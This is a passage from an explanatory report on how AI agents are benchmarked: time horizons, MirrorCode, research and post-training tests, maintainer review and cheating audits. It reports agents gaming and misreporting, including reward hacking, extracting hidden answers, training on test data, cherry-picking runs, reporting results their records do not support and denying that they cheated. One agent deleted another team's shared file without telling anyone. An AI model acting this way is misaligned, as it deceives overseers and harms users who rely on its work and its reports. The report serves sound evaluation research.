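METR replies that agents improved at about the same rate on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, with no sign of a plateau. This is some evidence for the trend, but even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically. In later work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole.

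Automatic scoring could affect how fast measured time horizons grow, as well as how long they are. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can recognise success. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that all of METR's original tasks could be scored automatically. Models might therefore be improving faster on METR's tasks than on work that nobody can score quickly. This seems to fit Naam's report that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

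In response to this objection, METR included tasks that require judgement in its November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

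METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Even so, apparently no one wanted to use the resulting evaluations. Matt Putz, one of the researchers who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

### The choice of curve

The logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes.

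Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the rapid growth in those years may come from the scale. There is less reason to doubt the growth since then, because horizons are now well past 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's own estimates also predicted results better on data they had held back.

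The half-life paper considers another curve, which assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. An agent with a four-hour half-life would succeed at 84% of one-hour tasks, compared with 77% under the logistic curve in the earlier example. The difference is larger for long tasks. At 16 hours, the half-life curve predicts 6% and the logistic curve 23%.

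The two curves agree at 50% by construction, so the choice between them affects the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. In this example, the 80% horizon is 77 minutes on the half-life curve and 48 minutes on the logistic curve. This difference matters to a company deciding which tasks it can safely leave to an agent, because it needs a success rate higher than 50%.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the growth of horizons in data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a fixed date. The rate of growth depends on the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's tasks. SWE-bench's time estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code, which may make the easier tasks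 look too short and the growth look too fast.

### MirrorCode

Epoch AI and METR have also built *MirrorCode*, a benchmark for much longer programming tasks. The agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original on different inputs and read the documentation. The new version has to produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent never sees.

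The 25 programs include command-line utilities, cryptography and compression tools, and interpreters, which run code written in another language. The agents have no internet access, so they can't download the original code. Because some tests are hidden, an agent can't pass just by storing the right answer to each test.

MirrorCode also gives agents much larger budgets than usual. Epoch AI notes that many software benchmarks spend only about $1–10 per attempt, even on tasks that would take a person weeks. One attempt at a large MirrorCode task ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

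The best-known result involves gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI between two and 17 weeks. Even at two weeks, the agent cost about $3 for each hour the engineer would have worked. The best versions of the rebuilt program passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an obscure command for editing dates.

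When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The best score is probably higher now because models have improved. The current leaderboard uses the 15 larger programs, each in two programming languages, and allows seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. Its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the original paper, which covered all 25 programs and more languages.

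The human times should be read with even more caution than METR's. Epoch AI estimated the range for gotree, and the upper end is more than eight times the lower end. The results may also be contaminated, because the programs are open source and the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt some programs they didn't seem to have memorized and failed to rebuild some they did seem to have memorized. It concludes that memorization may have helped but doesn't explain most of the results.

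Tasks like these suit agents unusually well. The original program specifies nearly everything the new one should do, so the agent doesn't have to decide what is worth building or ask what a client meant. It can also check its work against the original as often as needed. A toolkit with 40 commands divides easily into smaller parts, and a human would spend much of the time writing a large amount of fairly ordinary code. The METR staff member who replied to the LessWrong post said that MirrorCode was less representative than hoped of the tasks METR already used.

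The difference can be large. In the preliminary April results, Opus 4.6 also rebuilt the 16,000-line toolkit, although its horizon on METR's own tasks was about 12 hours. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, a 12-hour horizon implies a 16% chance of success on a two-week task and 3% on a 17-week one.

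## How are agents tested on research rather than ordinary programming?

Most research tests give an agent a question someone else has chosen, and many also give it a score to raise or a published result to match. Agents have improved quickly on these tests. Other tests require agents to carry out whole studies of unanswered questions. In one 2026 test, none of the 135 papers agents wrote met all the conditions scientists had set.

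### What research adds to programming

A programmer fixing a bug knows what the finished program should do. Suppose the researcher in the fine-tuning example wants to know whether splitting long documents produces a better model than shortening them. An agent could write the code for both methods fairly easily, but it would also have to choose which comparisons to run, decide whether a half-point difference is meaningful, and know when to give up on the idea.

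Noisy results can lead an agent to the wrong conclusion even when its code is correct. Suppose that splitting and shortening are equally good, but accuracy varies a little from run to run because training involves random choices. If the agent tries splitting ten times and compares the best run with a single run of shortening, splitting will come out ahead 10 times out of 11.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents behaved on InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI. The agents did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

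Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They point out that benchmarks mainly test software engineering and largely leave out the choice of ideas. The tests in this section differ in how many of these decisions they leave to the agent:

| Kind of test | What the agent receives | What it has to decide | Scorer |
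|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | A numerical measure and a time limit | How to raise the number | A program |
| Reproduction | A published paper, sometimes with its code | How to get the same results | A program, or a model with a checklist |
| Given direction | A paper, an idea for a follow-up and conditions for success | Which experiments to run and what they show | A model with a checklist |
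| Open question | A research question and a budget | Everything after the question | Experts on the question |
| Free choice | A broad field | The question as well | Conference reviewers |

### Raising a score within a time limit

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, consists of seven research-engineering problems, which human experts also attempted under time limits. For most of the problems, the agent can use a scoring function to see exactly how well it is doing, so it can make a change, check the score, and keep the change if the score went up. METR's later pilot study of AI uplift used the same kind of task.

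Agents did better than human experts when time was short, but the experts overtook them when both had longer. A comparison at two hours could therefore have given the opposite impression from one at the end of a long working day. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test of reproducing papers, found the same pattern.

Machine-learning competitions provide a human baseline with little extra work. On the website Kaggle, teams compete to build the model that makes the best predictions on a dataset, and the top teams win medals. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past competitions into tasks. The agent receives the description and the data, and has 24 hours and one graphics processor to produce its predictions. It can check that its file is in the right format, but not how well it scores. The benchmark then compares the agent's result with the competition's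 final human ranking. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, the agent must place in the top 10% to earn a bronze medal.

The comparison slightly favours the agents, because they can use techniques that didn't exist when some of the competitions took place. Many winning solutions are also public. The MLE-bench team forbids agents from looking them up and disqualifies code that closely resembles them, but a model may still use ideas from solutions in its training data.

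The best agent in the original study, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold designed for Kaggle, won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. With eight attempts at each competition, it medaled in 34.1%. Chan and colleagues found that agents did well when a standard approach worked but had trouble recovering from mistakes. The agents also managed resources badly. Some ran commands that exhausted the machine's memory, and giving GPT-4o a second processor made no clear difference, apparently because the model never tried to use it.

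Scores have since risen a great deal. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports medals in 43.56% of the full set of competitions. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in six of seven competitions (85.71%), with one attempt at each, but its developers selected those seven from the 22 simplest. Such a small sample is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%, so the result doesn't show that agents' medal rate on the whole benchmark has doubled.

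### Training another model

*PostTrainBench* (2026), a newer optimisation test, is closer to the work of an AI company. It tests post-training, the further training that developers use to turn a base model into a useful assistant. A base model has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one powerful processor. It has to find data, choose a training method and train the model to score as high as possible on the benchmark.

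In the original results, from March 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official versions, which the base models' developers had post-trained. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that by November, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had reached 36.5% on one of the base models, Qwen3-4B, compared with 44.8% for its official version. Agents thus went from under half of the official score to about four-fifths of it, although the second comparison covers only one base model.

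The average hides large differences between the target benchmarks:

| Target for Qwen3-4B | Base model | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 0% | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 21.1% | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) | 0.4% | 13.6% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average of all seven | 4.5% | 36.5% | 44.8% |

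The agent's version of the model beat the official one at calling functions, which mostly requires learning a strict format. It was far behind on open-ended requests, where there is no single format to learn. The agent also trains for one benchmark at a time, while the official version has to do everything reasonably well, so a company couldn't replace its own model with the agent's version just because of better function calling.

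The agent also does not choose what to work on. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), the test supplies the base model, the target benchmark, the means of measuring progress and the budget. A fixed target encourages shortcuts. In the original study, some agents trained on the test questions, and some downloaded a finished model instead of training one. AI companies also run their own private research tests.

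### Reproducing published work

Reproducing a study can mean rerunning its code or rebuilding the study from its description. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests the first. It uses 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science that had published their code and data, with three tasks for each paper. In the easiest, the agent receives the code's output and only has to find the right figures in it. In the hardest, it has to install the necessary software, work out which command to run, run it and answer questions about the results. The agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly.

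The best agent, based on GPT-4o, passed 60% of the easiest tasks and 21% of the hardest. That model is now more than two years old, so these figures don't indicate what agents can do today.

Scientists have trouble rerunning other people's code. Siegel and colleagues found that volunteers in a 2022 reproducibility challenge could fully reproduce only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data. But CORE-Bench tests agents only on studies from a website where the code is known to run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this selection. An agent taking the test never has to conclude that a result can't be reproduced, which is often the most useful thing a person checking a paper can find out.

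*PaperBench* tests the harder kind of reproduction, in which the agent has to write all the code itself without looking at the original code. The agent receives one of 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. After it finishes, the evaluators run its code on a clean machine, so the agent can't just write the expected numbers into a results file.

Few attempts succeed completely, so Starace and colleagues give partial credit. With the help of each paper's authors, they broke its contributions down into a tree of smaller and smaller requirements. The smallest are 8,316 criteria across the 20 papers, each of which the agent either meets or doesn't. Each criterion concerns whether the code for a step looks correct, whether the code ran, or whether the result matches the paper. The score for each larger requirement is a weighted average of the scores for the requirements directly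 below it.

Suppose a paper has a main finding with a weight of 3 and a minor one with a weight of 1. For the main finding, the agent writes correct code and runs it but gets a different result from the paper's, so it meets two of three equally weighted criteria. It never starts on the minor finding. Its score is (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 0)/4, or 50%, although it has reproduced neither finding. A PaperBench score therefore measures progress through the work rather than the share of findings that the agent reproduced.

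Grading one attempt takes an expert tens of hours. A model does it for about $66, and its grades matched human grades on 83% of criteria.

The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. Starace and colleagues also recruited people who had doctorates in machine learning or were studying for them. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

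In a longer run, o1 was ahead in the early hours, while the people were presumably still reading the paper. But its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours. Part of the problem was that models often stopped early, saying they had finished or were stuck. With a scaffold that prevented this, o1's average rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. These models are about two years old, and people would probably take much longer to overtake today's agents, if they still could.

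### Letting the agent answer an open question

Some developers have tested agents by submitting whole AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. One of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. This method lets the agent choose the research question, but reviewers are inconsistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which two committees at a major conference reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

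Kirgis and colleagues found two teams that had each written a paper but not yet published it. They gave each team's research question to an agent, then had the team, who knew the question best, review the agent's paper. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional processors for experiments.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. However, the agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

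The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and the authors said these ideas resembled their own, but both agents went wrong afterwards. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

AI reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses before the deadline. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. More time or money would probably not have helped them much.

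Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The scaffold is unlikely to be the main cause of the problems, because a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had nearly all the same ones.

### *Into the Unknown*

Expert reviews take days, so they are hard to repeat for every new model. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, collected the experts' standards in advance. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and specified what a successful study would have to do in each case. A model drafted the detailed instructions and grading criteria, and the scientists made 112 edits to them.

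In one task, the agent must find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails. In another, it must map where a plasma theory stops predicting simulation results. About half of the tasks are exploratory like these, with no single number to improve, so the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions it had to meet. It had internet access and no time limit. When it stopped, the team restarted it and asked it to check whether the work was complete, for up to five rounds. Nine agents attempted all 15 tasks, producing 135 papers.

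GPT-6 Astra graded each paper four times on three conditions:

1. Integrity: the paper describes honestly what the agent did.
2. Completeness: the paper, code and records include everything the task requires.
3. Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's standard for success.

A paper had to meet every criterion to pass, and none did. Only 21 passed the integrity check, and only one of those was complete.

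| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check | Integrity criteria met | Scientists' other criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90% | 80% |
| Each of the other six | 0 of 15 | 54–67% | 44–71% |

The all-or-nothing rule accounts for some of the failures. Each paper had to meet about 18 integrity criteria. If an agent met each one independently 90% of the time, only about 15% of its papers would pass. When Lee and colleagues lowered the requirement to 90% of the criteria, GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 13 papers and met the scientists' standard on four. Six of the nine agents still had no paper that passed the integrity check.

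### What counted as a defect

Lee and colleagues sorted the defects in the 114 papers that failed the integrity check into seven groups. Many papers had more than one.

| Defect | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code don't match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The agent used test data during development | 23 |
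| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Results for the existing method are wrong | 15 |
| The agent wrote results into the code and presented them as computed | 2 |

Many of these integrity defects are relatively minor. In examples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues collected from the grader's explanations, one paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repeats when the agent had run nine.

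Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 reported results that the agent's records didn't support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files as the result of something else. For example, one agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the score belonged to the method it was trying to improve on. The other six were not in the files, which doesn't prove that the agents invented them, since an agent could have calculated a number without saving it.

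Most of the unsupported numbers were therefore real results in the wrong place. Misplaced and invented results both mislead readers, but they need different remedies. Having the agent insert numbers into its paper automatically from the results files could reduce copying errors, but it would do little to stop an agent from inventing data.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to find out why the work fell short. In 58, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to run a set of experiments at two settings but scheduled four of them at only one. It then used the same faulty schedule to build a program that checked for missing experiment runs, and the program reported that all 41 were complete. In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it hadn't met a requirement but carried on, often listing the shortfall as a limitation.

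The most common failure on the scientists' other criteria was that required files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments, were missing or inadequate. This happened in 128 of the 135 papers. Human scientists might forget some of these too, and there is no human score for comparison because nobody had pursued these directions before. But the failures were not limited to record-keeping, since 83 papers missed the scientific targets and 104 had inadequate analysis or explanation.

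### Can a model judge research?

GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers along with the other agents', and came first. To test the grading, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to review papers by three other agents without knowing which agent wrote each one. The automatic grades matched all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, but an overly harsh grader would have matched them too. On scientific quality and impact, the grades matched about two-thirds of the criticisms that the criteria covered. None of these papers was by Astra, so the check can't show whether Astra favours its own work.

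Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers for integrity. It passed 12, while Astra had passed six. Both graders ranked OpenAI's agents first as a group, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models third, so Astra's lead probably isn't just favouritism. The number of papers that pass is much less certain than the order of the groups.

### What the scores show about research ability

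The same model can perform very differently on different tests. GPT-5.6 Sol trained models to about four-fifths of the official score on PostTrainBench, but none of its 15 papers in *Into the Unknown* met the scientists' standard. This is partly because PostTrainBench gives partial credit and *Into the Unknown* doesn't. The tasks also differ. An agent on PostTrainBench can measure its progress at any time, so it knows whether an idea has worked. In an exploratory study, it has to decide what would count as evidence, and the agents in both 2026 studies of open-ended work had the most trouble with this.

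Reproduction is also easier than original research because agents have the paper to work from. On PaperBench they can't see the grading criteria, but they know from the paper which experiments were worth running and roughly what the results should be. If they get a different result, they know to look for a mistake, whereas a researcher with a surprising new result has to work out whether it is correct.

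Tests without a numerical target or a known answer come closest to research, but their results are the hardest to trust. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two questions because each needed an expert willing to spend days on a review. The test in *Into the Unknown* is easier to repeat, but two graders disagreed about how many papers were honest, and honesty should be easier to judge than quality.

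There is still a strong case that the easier tests measure something important. Chan and colleagues chose the MLE-bench tasks to reflect the everyday skills of engineers at leading AI companies, such as preparing data, training models and running experiments. Epoch AI's interviews suggested that this kind of work takes up much of a researcher's day, and planning is only a tiny share of what agents write for OpenAI's researchers. New research also often includes reproduction, since a new method needs an old one to compare it with. An agent that could do only these things would still save a researcher a great deal of time.

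Much of AI development may also consist of improving results on agreed measures, such as how fast a model trains. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research. They list several cases in which agents have beaten human results on such measures, including the speed of training a small language model. If most progress comes from improvements like these, optimisation tests are a better guide to agents' effect on AI research than their narrowness suggests.

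The value of the experiments still depends on someone choosing them well. In the two studies that the original authors rejected, the agents used hundreds of hours of processor time and had no serious engineering failures, but they made little progress on either question.

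## When an agent passes the test, has it done the work?

An agent that passes the test has not always done the work. Some work passes the tests but isn't good enough to use, and some agents pass by cheating. In a 2026 study by METR, open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified. Cheating can distort a measurement even more. METR's estimates of one model's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

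### Tests and reviewers

Automatic tests check whether code gives the right results. A project's maintainers also care whether other people can read the code, test it and change it later. Judging the work on all of these qualities together is called holistic scoring.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two methods on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in a basic scaffold, passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and found none that a project could accept without further work.

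The four of those 15 changes that had passed the tests all came with too few tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar errors. One didn't do what the task required, which the tests hadn't caught. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish the changes that had passed, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for the whole task. The estimate is very rough, but it suggests the agent's unfinished work still had some value.

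How much these faults matter depends on what the code is for. The two projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards. In the fine-tuning example, missing documentation would matter if the whole team came to rely on the document-splitting script, but hardly at all if the researcher used it once and deleted it. Splitting the documents incorrectly would be a problem in both cases.

### What the maintainers turned down

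For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI, and asked them to review each one much as they would a real contribution.

Reviewers don't always agree on what is good enough, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes. The projects had accepted every one of them years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score would be 50%.

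After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than the automatic test scores. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs, and some broke other parts of the project. Others worked but were badly written, for example because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

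Overly strict reviewers don't seem to explain the gap. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted any passing change that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human-written changes met this standard, but the models still scored only about half as high as they did on automatic tests.

The effect on time horizons was larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about eight minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. A time horizon can fall this far because success rates change slowly with task length. With the slope of 0.6 per doubling from the earlier example, a drop in the success rate from 70% to 35% makes the horizon about five times shorter. These horizons also seem to use the maintainers' unadjusted decisions, so part of the difference comes from how strict the maintainers were with everyone.

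The study has some important limits:

- The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to the review. Human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review.
- The maintainers didn't have the automatic checks they normally use. They also agreed to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.
- The study covers one benchmark and one scaffold, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems with code quality.
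- All five models are now more than a year old. Over the period studied, Anthropic's newer models produced fewer changes that failed the tests and then fewer that were badly written, so today's agents would probably do better.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, but this difference mostly disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

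METR accepted none of the agent's work in the 2025 comparison, a much worse result than in the maintainer study, but the tasks were also far larger. The human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the maintainer study. METR's staff also expected the agent to write adequate tests, while the maintainers did not.

Tests can also reject good work, as OpenAI found in its audits. In METR's study, the maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and found a valid change for only one task. This rate is far lower than OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified would suggest, but OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that its model had trouble with. METR's sample was also small and not random. One case in 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%.

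### Letting people judge the finished work

Some benchmarks don't use automatic tests. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on freelance websites. Most are outside software, in fields such as architecture, product design, video production and data analysis. The benchmark leaves out some programming work, such as back-end development, because it is hard to judge on the evaluators' web platform. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

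The agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the work. A trained evaluator compares it with the professional's version and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's by this standard. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

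The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. By November 2026, the best rate had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which compares that model with several others:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high effort) | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

Even a 20-point lead is far larger than chance would explain with this many projects. It also shows how quickly agents can improve on work that isn't scored automatically. This is some evidence that they are getting better at more than passing automatic tests, although little of the work resembles AI research.

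The human evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgements were reliable, because nearly all the work was bad. Two evaluators who each approved a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The best agent now succeeds on around 40% of projects, so there are probably many more close decisions, and agreement could be lower.

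Evaluating this way is also slow and expensive, so most coding benchmarks still use automatic tests, which an agent can sometimes pass without doing the work.

### Passing by cheating

An agent can cheat by finding a published answer, changing the tests that check its work, or exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. NIST, the US government's standards agency, defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule. If an agent finds the answer online and nobody told it not to look, it may have done nothing wrong, but its score no longer measures whether it can solve the problem.

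Others define cheating more narrowly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it is outside the scope of the task or explicitly prohibited, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Cheating rates from different organisations therefore aren't directly comparable.

Reinforcement learning probably encourages this behaviour, because an agent that fools the scorer gets the same reward as one that does the work. Companies try to remove such loopholes from their training tasks but don't find them all.

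*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that models exploited faults in METR's scoring code even though they seemed to know that users wouldn't want this. When METR asked, the models disavowed such strategies. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models that AISI tested in July 2026 cheated and that most wouldn't admit it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The AISI tests used cybersecurity tasks, so the rates for ordinary programming could be quite different.

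Cheating has also affected benchmarks that companies use to compare coding agents. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor had a model read 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-Bench Pro. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

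Rogero also cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode. That rate may not apply to the published version of the benchmark, but it is a good reason to check how an agent got an impressive result.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's models, but more capable models cheated less on a benchmark called SpecBench.

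### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but here it published estimates for three ways of treating those runs:

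| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the middle estimate is nearly meaningless.

An invented example shows how one scoring choice can have such a large effect. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, solving two honestly, failing four and cheating on four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if METR leaves those attempts out and 60% if cheating counts as success. On a curve with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, those rates correspond to horizons of about 3, 7 and 26 hours.

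The real difference was even larger, probably because the slope changed too. If an agent appears to succeed at most of the long tasks, its success rate hardly falls as tasks get longer, so the fitted curve is flatter. On a curve half as steep, the longest horizon in the example would be about 60 times the shortest instead of eight times. An estimate of 270 hours is also far longer than METR's tasks.

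Leaving out the runs with cheating removes data unevenly. In METR's measurement, it left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. It can also make an agent look better than it is if the agent cheats mainly when it can't solve a task, because the runs left out would mostly have been failures.

Counting cheating as failure can instead understate the agent's ability, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. But the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours isn't a firm lower limit, since METR would have counted any cheating it missed as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

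METR didn't treat any of the three figures as a reliable measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model probably wasn't far ahead of its competitors. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its report, but says their review didn't change its conclusions.

### Gray Swan's comparison

METR noticed cheating while trying to measure something else, but the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, measures it directly. Launched in December 2026, the tracker reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

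| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The scenarios cover tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and acting without permission. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

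This resembles the fine-tuning example, in which the agent deletes old copies of the model because the disk is full. In such a case, the agent does what the researcher asked in a way the researcher would object to, but it has no test to cheat on.

Agents with the same average cheating rate can differ in where they cheat. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%, and so would an agent that cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A user could avoid the first agent's cheating by not giving it that type of task, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

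The small differences near the top may also be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

### How evaluators look for cheating

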